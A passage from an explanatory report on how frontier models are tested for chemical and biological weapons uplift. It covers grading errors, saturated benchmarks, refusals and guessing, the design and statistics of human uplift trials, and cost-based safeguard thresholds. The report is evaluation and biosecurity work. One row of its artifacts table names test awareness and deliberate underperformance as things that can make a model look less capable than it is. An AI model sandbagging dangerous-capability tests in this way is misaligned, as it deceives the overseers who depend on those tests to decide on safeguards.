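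Graders also make mistakes, and automated ones can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Anthropic says the automatic scoring on the DNA-synthesis test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work biologically. Chemists testing Mythos 5 also had trouble judging its answers, because it presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or made them up. They could only tell the difference by redoing the calculation. A grader who rewards specific, fluent answers will give such a model too much credit.

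The same preference for detail can lower a score. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology planning task, just below Anthropic's mark of 0.80, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme, not to a loss of capability. If a developer had relied on that score alone, a change in writing style would have altered the test's result.

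If experts regrade a sample of answers, the evaluator can correct the overall pass rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect blood tests:

true success rate = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f is the share of bad answers it passes. If the grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, an observed pass rate of 34% corresponds to a true success rate of 20%. The guessing correction is the same formula with s = 1 and f = 1/k.

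The correction formula still requires someone to know which answers are good, and in biology that often depends on experts' opinions about what would work. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can check whether an attack works by running it against a test computer, but nobody can safely check a weapon design that way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues more generally that biological risk is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber risk.

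### What written tests leave out

Sceptics emphasize somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skills that people learn only through practice. Most capability tests are written, so a model can do well on them without being able to help a novice overcome a lack of these skills. Written tests also tend to ignore how hard it is to obtain a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

Some of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 show a gap between passing planning tests and producing feasible plans, even before any laboratory work. The model passed both planning tests, but when the company's science fellows worked with it on harder, open-ended designs, reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows also had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,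 according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. The comparison is rough because these tasks differed from the planning tests.

Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss physical skill, but think sceptics may overstate how much that skill matters. Expert virologists don't seem to rank it well above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is a matter of judgment, such as recognizing why an experiment failed, and a written test can measure that. Many people also have access to laboratories already.

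The most direct check is a trial in which novices carry out a harmless task in a real laboratory with and without the model. Ho and Berg warn that such trials may also overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or the organizers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find, and may underestimate it if they are much shorter than a real attempt.

### When nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so the result no longer separates hazardous models from harmless ones. Ho and Berg found that AI systems mostly scored below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 but had near-perfect scores on most of them by mid-2025.

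An easy test can still help rule out danger. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide someone through a complicated project. If it can, the evaluator has learned little, because many harmless models can too. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on the public benchmarks is a good sign of minimal added risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous.

The pass rates below are invented to illustrate the argument. The example assumes that, before the test, there is a 20% chance the model is hazardous.

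| Test | Hazardous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of hazard after a pass | Chance of hazard after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, when new | 99% | 30% | 45% | 0.4% |
| Same test, once saturated | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Easy test, when new, with weak elicitation | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Hard test | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Passing the saturated test barely changes the probability that a model is hazardous. Failing it is still informative, but hardly any model fails. The third row matters more for safety. Failing an easy test is reassuring only because a hazardous model would almost never fail it, which is no longer true if elicitation is weak or the model refuses. In this example, those problems make it almost 20 times as likely that a model that fails is hazardous. Evaluators who want to use an easy test to show that a model is safe therefore have to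 be especially careful about anything that artificially lowers scores.

Passing the hard test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it leaves the probability of danger at 15%, close to where it started. Using both kinds of test is better than using either alone, although the results will be inconclusive for a model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one.

A model can beat human experts on a test without saturating it. In 2025, Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because its model had passed the expert average, but Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Scoring an old test differently can also sometimes make it more informative. When recent models became hard to tell apart on the RNA task, Anthropic began reporting how well they predicted the top 5% of sequences, which separated them better.

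Tests can also fail to keep up with models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate at each level. If A is the area under the detection rate between the threshold and the AI system's true level, then

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−A)

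Suppose the threshold is 5 and the detection rate is a constant 0.5. Evaluators will miss a system at level 6 about 61% of the time and a system at level 10 about 8% of the time. If the rate is 2, they will miss the level 6 system only about 14% of the time. Better tests also shorten the delay in detection. If danger rises by one level per period, evaluators who detect the crossing do so after an average of 0.5 periods at the higher rate and 1.5 at the lower.

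The results get much worse if nobody has built tests for the most dangerous abilities. When the detection rate above level 6 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of missing a system that has reached level 10 rises from 8% to about 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of a miss is above 80% even when the easier tests are excellent. Tests below the threshold can show that a system is getting close to it, but not that the system has crossed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests of abilities near the current level and tests of more dangerous ones.

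Their numbers are only illustrations, based on the assumption that tests never produce false alarms. Evaluators can use the model to think about misses and delays, but not to work out how many tests are enough once the harm from false alarms is also counted.

### Epoch AI's review and what has changed

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's review of biology testing at eight companies. Shortly before, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had dangerous capabilities. Automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common public benchmarks were the VCT, LAB-Bench (general biology tasks) and WMDP (multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge). All but the VCT were close to saturation.

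They considered the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP often resembled a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asked models to find errors that its designers had inserted into public laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct versions.

Many of the other evaluations had too little public detail for outsiders to judge. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Taken literally, this would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg also found no published information about biology testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

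They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. These conclusions are consistent, because weak evidence can justify acting when the probability of danger needed to act is low.

By late 2026, the evidence had improved in some ways. Anthropic had dropped LAB-Bench from its weapons tests for the Mythos models and added unpublished design tasks and more exercises with human experts. Outsiders could also compare more companies, because Reflection's comparison of thirteen open-weight models included Chinese ones.

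But the VCT is a less useful dividing line than it was, because Anthropic's recent models all score between 0.55 and 0.59 on its updated version, well above the experts. The most important decisions now depend on human judgment. MCNAIR estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, and criticizes Anthropic for not having outsiders assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. Ho and Berg described questions that were too easy, but the problem now is that outsiders can't easily check the expert exercises.

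### Why chemistry has fewer tests

All five kinds of automated test in Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 concerned biology. WMDP, a benchmark from outside Anthropic, also leans toward biology, with 1,273 questions on it and 408 on chemistry.

Evaluators with limited time probably start with biology because contagious agents could do far more harm. Biology also has a specialist test builder, SecureBio, which helped create all three automated tests Anthropic uses for known biological weapons. These reasons explain the priority, but they don't show that models are less capable in chemistry. Experts who tested Mythos 5 rated its chemical uplift higher than its median biological uplift.

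Most of the chemical evidence comes from small human exercises. In a trial of Mythos 5, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. For Mythos 5.1, three chemists gave the model an average rating of 2, which rises to 3 without the one who gave it a 0. An automated test could show whether that chemist had found a real weakness or had trouble getting good answers from the model, though it couldn't settle the disagreement.

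With so little evidence, an evaluator's estimate should stay closer to where it started. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being hazardous in each field. If a positive result is five times as likely from a hazardous model as from a harmless one, it raises the probability to 68%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the probability rises to 39%. Negative results of the same strengths would lower the original 30% to 8% and 22%. A clearance or alarm based on weak chemical tests should change people's level of concern less than the same result from biological tests.

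A threshold that covers both fields, such as CB-1, hides this difference. Anthropic's automated evidence for its CB-1 judgment on Mythos 5.1 concerns only biology, so the chemical part of that judgment could be a false alarm even if the biological part is correct.

### Why opposite biases don't cancel

Artifacts that push a score in opposite directions may not balance. Suppose an evaluator gives two models a test with four options per question and wants to flag any model that can answer at least 75% of the questions without guessing. Each model refuses some questions at random and guesses when it can't otherwise answer.

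| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 60% | 90% |
| Questions it refuses | 20% | 40% |
| Score with refusals marked wrong | 56% | 56% |
| Score after correcting only for refusals | 70% | 93% |
| Score after correcting for refusals and guessing | 60% | 90% |

The biases nearly cancel for Model A, whose score is only 4 points too low. Model B gets the same score, although its actual capability is well above the threshold. Correcting only for refusals shows that Model B is above the threshold but leaves Model A's score 10 points too high. An evaluator who corrects one bias should therefore look for others before trusting the new score.

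Even if two biases cancel out for one model, they might not for the next, which might refuse more often or have been trained on more of the test questions. In the tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the licensing-exam questions and GPT-5 refused none.

Developers may also look harder for flaws that make a score too high than for flaws that make it too low. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to investigate an alarming score and accept a reassuring one. Bova and colleagues list this among the obstacles to good testing. They describe how people under a deadline may dismiss warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. This would lead to too many misses even if the original tests were unbiased.

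Evaluators could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which checks to run and running them whatever the score. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* goes further and proposes fixing warning triggers in advance that respond to partial evidence, so that any remaining bias favours caution. That makes sense where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but evaluators should apply this preference for caution only once, when they set the threshold. If they also raise their probability estimate to be cautious, they count the harm of a miss twice.

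Some artifacts cannot be reliably corrected. The evaluator can still estimate the largest effect each could plausibly have, calculate the highest and lowest values of p that result, and check whether the decision is the same at both.

| Artifact | Usual effect on the result | How to detect it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Plot scores against budget and number of attempts | Raise the budget until scores level off or exceed attackers' means |
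| Missing tools or time | Too low | Read the logs for errors and timeouts | Fix the tools and repeat the affected runs |
| Early version of the model | Usually too low | Give both versions the same tasks | Repeat important tests on the final version |
| Out-of-date results | Too low | Retest with current tools | Set a retesting date at release |
| Refusals scored as inability | Too low | Count refusals separately and calculate both extremes | Test a version without refusal training |
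| Test awareness or deliberate underperformance | Probably too low | Compare dangerous tasks with similar harmless ones | Try to recover the ability with further training |
| Questions seen in training | Too high | Compare scores on old and newly written questions | Keep test questions unpublished |
| Guessing | Too high | Compare question formats | Subtract the expected gain from guessing |
| Weak human baseline | Too high | Check the participants' skill, time and incentives | Recruit stronger participants and report the best as well as the average |
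| Grader error | Either, but too high when fluent text wins credit | Have experts regrade a sample without seeing the first grade | Adjust the pass rate for the grader's errors |
| Missing hands-on skill | Too high | Compare written results with laboratory performance | Run a trial with a harmless laboratory task |
| Saturation | A pass says little | Check whether nearly all recent models pass | Add harder tests, including some above the threshold |

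## Running human trials and reading their results

Uplift trials give people the same task with and without the model and compare how they do. This tests whether a beginner would ask the model the right question and then manage to carry out the answer, which written tests can't show. Even a good trial leaves some uncertainty about how much the model helps, so the organizers also have to decide whether to guard against a false alarm or a miss when they interpret the result.

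### How an uplift trial works

Organizers start by choosing participants who resemble the people they are worried about. In Amazon's study of one of its own models, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants in the chemical and biological parts needed at least one college course in the field but could not have finished a degree in it.

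Researchers should then assign the model at random, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by luck. The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI. This is getting harder because search engines now include AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, suggests keeping the comparison group away from certain search engines or websites. AI use in the comparison group makes a model look safer than it is. For example, if a model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, and 30% of the comparison group secretly use it, that group succeeds 8% of the time and the measured uplift shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.

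*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does better alone than with a person, the participants are not getting the best results it can produce, and a more skilled user might.

Scorers shouldn't know which participants had the model. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), two couriers who did no scoring collected the samples, and staff assessed both groups' samples in mixed batches. In Amazon's study, facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from written plans before experts read them.

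The organizers should also fix the main outcome, the statistical test and the meaning of a positive result before they see the data. On one task in the laboratory trial, the advantage of having AI was not quite significant among everyone assigned to a group (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). A team that chose its main analysis after seeing the data could have reported whichever result it preferred. Hong and colleagues had specified that the main analysis would include everyone. They lowered the pass mark for another task after the laboratory work had ended, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have aimed the change at a particular result.

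### What three trials found

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through harmless tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet. The other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received any training in laboratory technique.

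The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Most of the other results leaned towards the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), but they designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

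A study of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%.

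The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. The design was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial's. Ten people from fields such as English and film answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. The results on the written benchmarks therefore depend on ten people, however many questions they answered. Still, the design alone is unlikely to have produced an effect this large, and even the lower end of the interval is a substantial uplift.

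Amazon's July 2026 study tested written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues count 527 "red teams", their term for the participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. In each field, roughly 45 people planned with only the internet and roughly 45 planned with the model. A third group planned with the internet for six hours, then revised their plans with the model in a later four-hour session. Experts scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from.

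The experts also rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones as expert-level or better, yet only the radiological field met Amazon's rule for material uplift. Both can be true because uplift depends on how much better plans made with the model were than plans made without it, while the expert-level ratings covered only plans made with it.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Amazon |
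|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 527 red teams in four fields |
| Task | Hands-on laboratory work | Questions and coding problems | Written plans |
| Main outcome | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy across eight benchmarks | Experts' scores with and without the model |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Material uplift in the radiological field only |

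*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The first two trials fit that explanation, since they took place at about the same time and used many of the same models. They also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, whereas participants in the laboratory had to complete a whole sequence of tasks, so help with one task would often not show up in the final count.

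### How the decision rule chooses between errors

Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one of the experts' scores improved by at least 10% of that score's range, and the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for testing many scores. Both conditions had to hold in two comparisons. The first compared people who planned with the model from the start with people who planned without it. The second compared the third group's revised plans with their own first attempts.

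Requiring two tests to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose an evaluator runs two independent tests, each with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift of the size that matters) and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no uplift. If both tests must detect an uplift, the evaluator detects a real one 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If either test is enough, those rates rise to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% and 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

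| Rule | Real uplift detected | Real uplift missed | False alarms when there is no uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Both tests must be positive | 64% | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either test is enough | 96% | 4% | 9.75% |

Switching from "both" to "either" avoids 32 misses per 100 hazardous models and adds 9.5 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. With p as the probability of hazard before testing, B as the harm from a miss and C as the harm from a false alarm, "either" is the better rule when

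p × 0.32 × B > (1 − p) × 0.095 × C

If the model has a 20% chance of being hazardous, "either" is better once a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance is only 1%, a miss has to be about 29 times as bad. An evaluator who considers a miss 99 times as bad should use "either" in each case, and "both" makes sense only for a model that is almost certainly harmless.

Amazon's two comparisons are not independent, because both include the third group's first attempts in their baseline. If that group did poorly on those attempts by chance, both comparisons would overstate the uplift. This correlation makes the "both" rule behave more like a single test, with more false alarms and fewer misses than the table shows.

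The second comparison has another weakness. Nobody came back for the second session without the model, so the improvement in the revised plans combines the model's help with the benefit of four more hours. This matters most for the chemical plans, which improved on operational measures when people revised them with the model, even though planning with the model from the start did not produce material uplift. An "either" rule might have raised an alarm here, with no way to tell whether the model or the extra time was responsible. Bringing back half the internet-only group to revise without the model would have separated the two effects.

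After the radiological result, Amazon gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters. It then retested the model under the same framework, and the model no longer met the criteria. With the tests in the table, an unchanged model would pass a retest under a "both" rule 36% of the time, so a developer should retest a fix under a rule at least as sensitive as the one that raised the alarm.

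Testing many scores at once also increases false alarms. If a study tests 20 independent scores, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Amazon used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 scores, each is tested at the 0.25% level, which lowers a test's power from 80% to about 40%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend publishing results with and without the correction. OpenAI's early trial, for example, found at most a mild uplift that was not significant after correction, according to Gupta and colleagues.

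Requiring a minimum effect is sensible, because a large enough trial can make a trivial difference statistically significant. But Amazon applied the minimum to the measured difference, which can be higher or lower than the true one. If the model's true effect were exactly 10% of the range, the measured effect would fall short about half the time. Two independent comparisons would both reach 10% only about a quarter of the time, even before the significance test. An evaluator who wants to detect effects of 10% reliably needs either a lower cut-off for the measured effect or a rule based on the whole confidence interval.

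Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep 5% and raise the power to at least 95%, because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% at the 0.5% level. The stricter level suits a scientist who wants to establish that AI causes uplift, but a developer using it to decide whether to add safeguards would miss about half the hazardous models to avoid a few unnecessary restrictions.

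### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The internet group in the laboratory trial had five successes. Under the test that Hong and colleagues used, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant, so even ten, double the internet group's number, would not have been enough.

The team had expected more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, Hong and colleagues estimate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

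Rare outcomes need large trials. An approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a is 1.645. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%.

| Success rate without and with the model | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
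|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 37 | 64 |
| 1% and 5% | about 220 | about 390 |
| 5% and 10% | about 340 | about 600 |
| 1% and 2% | about 1,800 | about 3,200 |

The first two rows both describe a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would concern an evaluator. Detecting it takes about six times as many people when only 1% succeed without help. An evaluator who doesn't know the baseline should run a pilot first, because a task that is too hard can ruin a trial. Counting intermediate steps also helps, since more people reach them than finish the task, but it assumes that those who got further would eventually have finished.

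A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". For the main outcome in the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better, so the largest uplift the trial does not rule out is about 7 points. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success more than two and a half times as likely.

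Whether this is reassuring depends on the minimum effect of interest. Righetti's estimate of the harm from a miss assumed an AI that raises science graduates' success at making a virus by 10 percentage points. The interval excludes an increase that large, at least for these participants, tasks and models. It also excludes a fivefold uplift, but not a doubling. If AI made everyone in Righetti's calculation 2.62 times as likely to succeed, expected deaths would rise by about 3,200 a year, from 2,000. This is a rough upper figure, not a finding, but an evaluator who reported only "no significant difference" would have omitted it.

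Trial designers can also set the minimum effect by asking people how a result would change their view of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Righetti's method would give a fivefold increase in that likelihood if everything else stayed the same. The forecasters presumably expected other obstacles to limit how much the uplift raised the risk, and someone who agrees can set the minimum effect higher.

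Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for claims that a model is safe. The evaluator sets the largest tolerable effect in advance and clears the model only if the entire interval lies within that limit. In the laboratory trial, the model would pass with a limit of 10 points but not with a limit of 5. This test puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small trial produces a wide interval and the model fails. Under an ordinary significance test, a developer can get a reassuring result by running a small trial.

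Reflection's trial of its Beam model had ten people per model, so an equivalence test with any reasonable limit would have been inconclusive. Even if all ten people using a model fail, a true success rate as high as 26% is compatible with the data at the 95% level.

### From novices to skilled teams

All three trials studied people with little training, so they are most relevant to thresholds like Anthropic's CB-1, though they don't fully match even those. CB-1 includes science and engineering graduates, but most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the relevant field. A null result with these groups doesn't show whether a graduate would have done better.

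More skilled people may gain either more or less from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. The study by Zhang and colleagues indirectly supports the idea that people with basic training gain more than novices. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%, so a user who knew when to trust the model could have nearly doubled the novices' score.

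The laboratory trial adds little here. Participants with more biology experience were no more likely to succeed at growing cells with AI, but no one had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so their experience varied little.

Gupta and colleagues excluded experts partly because the experts' existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. That reason is weak, since a fair comparison group would contain equally able experts. Their better reason was that safety frameworks mostly concern people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level concern experts developing new weapons, so trials with novices cannot show that a model falls below either threshold.

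In an article published by the evaluation group METR (2026), Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, explains why expert trials are harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, their work needs closer oversight, and judging whether new research has succeeded is harder than scoring an established procedure. Small expert trials will have wide uncertainty intervals, so evaluators should treat a null result from one as inconclusive.

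### Keeping up with new models

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. As they appeared, the organizers gave participants the ones from companies in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version instead, so that it is clear which system the result describes. This gives a cleaner estimate, but the model may be out of date by publication. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, and newer models have since overtaken all those their participants used.

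A finding of no uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of uplift. If a model gives novices real uplift, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably does too. When a trial finds no uplift, though, the successor may have gained the ability its predecessor lacked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot with ten participants, makes a related point when it cautions against using such a study as a single baseline for AI systems in general.

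Righetti proposes running quick written benchmarks for every release and a full trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still mean what evaluators think. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the benchmark LAB-Bench. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would save time, but each trial supplies only one or a few data points. The contrast between the laboratory and computer-based results also suggests that high scores are a poor guide to hands-on success.

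Benchmarks and trials can also work as two stages, with trials run only on models that the benchmarks flag. Suppose the benchmarks flag 95% of hazardous models and 30% of harmless ones, and the trial then has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two stages err independently, both flag only 1.5% of harmless models, but 14.5% of hazardous models go undetected because the trial misses some that the benchmarks caught.

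The more power a trial has, the more reassuring a null result should be. If a model has a 20% chance of being hazardous before testing, the benchmark flag raises that to 44%. A null result from a trial with 90% power then lowers it to about 8%. If the trial has only 36% power, as the laboratory trial had to detect a doubling of the odds, a null result after months of work lowers it only to 35%.

A developer can reduce the harm from misses while it waits for a trial by putting provisional safeguards on any model that the benchmarks flag. Righetti's schedule assumes that developers can tighten safeguards later if a trial turns out badly, and that misuse in the meantime is unlikely enough to tolerate. Neither assumption is safe for an open-weight model, so it needs its trial before release.

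## Setting the threshold and choosing safeguards and release

Once an evaluator has estimates of B, C and p, they can make the decision with a few lines of arithmetic. Knowing how far to trust the answer is harder, because other reasonable estimates may reverse it.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a closed model and must decide whether to add biology safeguards. Every value in this table is an assumption.

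| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Harm from a hazardous model without safeguards | $100 billion a year |
| Share of that harm that safeguards would avert | 50% |
| Time until an equally capable open-weight model appears | 3 months |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1 billion or $5 billion |
| Probability of hazard before testing | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the test | 90% |
| Specificity of the test | 60% |

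The first figure is Righetti's estimate, rounded. Over three months, a hazardous model would do $25 billion of harm, and safeguards would avert half of it, so B is $12.5 billion. If a false alarm costs $1 billion, the threshold probability is

1 / (1 + 12.5) ≈ 7.4%

and if it costs $5 billion, the threshold is

5 / (5 + 12.5) ≈ 28.6%

Both costs are far above the $150 million of working time that life scientists might lose in three months, which leaves room to add the harm from delayed treatments. At $8.75 million per life, the $4 billion between them equals about 460 deaths.

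Before testing, the 20% probability that the model is hazardous lies between the two thresholds, so the developer should add safeguards if a false alarm costs $1 billion and leave them off if it costs $5 billion. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be hazardous, and the test would flag 180 of those and 320 of the 800 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of hazard to 180/500, or 36%, and a negative result lowers it to 20/500, or 4%. Since 36% is above both thresholds and 4% is below both, the developer should add safeguards after a positive result and leave them off after a negative one, whichever cost is right.

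If weak elicitation cuts the test's sensitivity to 70%, the test misses 60 of the 200 hazardous models, and a model that tests negative has a 60/540, or 11%, chance of being hazardous. That is above the 7.4% threshold for a developer who thinks a false alarm costs $1 billion, so that developer should add safeguards even though the test cleared the model. A developer who puts the cost at $5 billion would not need to add them.

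The average loss under each policy shows how much the weak test matters. A miss counts as $12.5 billion here.

| Policy | Average loss if a false alarm costs $1 billion | Average loss if it costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Always add safeguards | $0.80 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Never add safeguards | $2.50 billion | $2.50 billion |
| Follow the test, 90% sensitivity | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
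| Follow the test, 70% sensitivity | $1.07 billion | $2.35 billion |

With the cheaper false alarm, following the weak test is worse than ignoring it and adding safeguards anyway.

B should be the harm averted minus the burden on scientists, because safeguards impose that burden whether or not the model is hazardous. The calculation above assumes that $12.5 billion is the figure after this subtraction. If it is the figure before, the thresholds become 1/12.5, or 8%, and 5/12.5, or 40%. The first threshold barely changes, but the second rises above 36%, so in that case a positive result would no longer justify safeguards.

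### Which inputs would reverse the decision

An evaluator can find the weak points in a decision by changing one input at a time until the answer flips. These are the results when a false alarm costs $1 billion:

| Input | Assumed value | No safeguards even after a positive result | Safeguards even after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm | $100 billion | Below $14 billion | Above $192 billion |
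| Share averted | 50% | Below 7% | Above 96% |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1 billion | Above $7 billion | Below $0.52 billion |
| Probability before testing | 20% | Below 3.4% | Above 32% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | Below 13% | Below 81% |

The developer should add safeguards after a positive result even with the six experts' lower estimate of the harm, about $17.5 billion a year. But modest changes in the starting probability, the sensitivity or the cost of a false alarm would overturn the decision to trust a negative result. This developer should therefore spend any remaining time on elicitation rather than on refining the harm estimate.

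A developer who thinks a false alarm costs $5 billion can safely follow a negative result. After a positive result, however, safeguards are no longer worthwhile if the yearly harm is below $71 billion or if they avert less than 36% of it.

Developers may easily overestimate the share averted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Contractors may be a low-risk group, but a developer who estimated the share from a filter's test results would not have allowed for such a gap.

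If the burden on users accumulates at the same rate as the harm, doubling the three-month period doubles both B and C and leaves the threshold unchanged. A longer period lowers the threshold only to the extent that C includes one-off costs, such as building a classifier.

The test can affect the decision only if the starting probability is between 3.4% and 32%. Whatever the result, the developer should leave safeguards off below that range and add them above it. For known weapons, Anthropic seems to put its newest models above the range, since it assumed that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities unless compelling evidence showed otherwise.

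### Choosing among graded responses

A developer has more options than a full set of safeguards or none. It can monitor use and ban suspicious accounts, filter a narrow or a broad range of requests, or postpone the release. The evaluator should compare each response with the next weaker one:

threshold for a step = extra cost / (extra cost + extra harm averted)

The table below splits the $1 billion package from the worked decision into three steps and adds a delay. The split is another assumption.

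| Response | Extra harm averted if the model is hazardous | Extra cost if it is harmless | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
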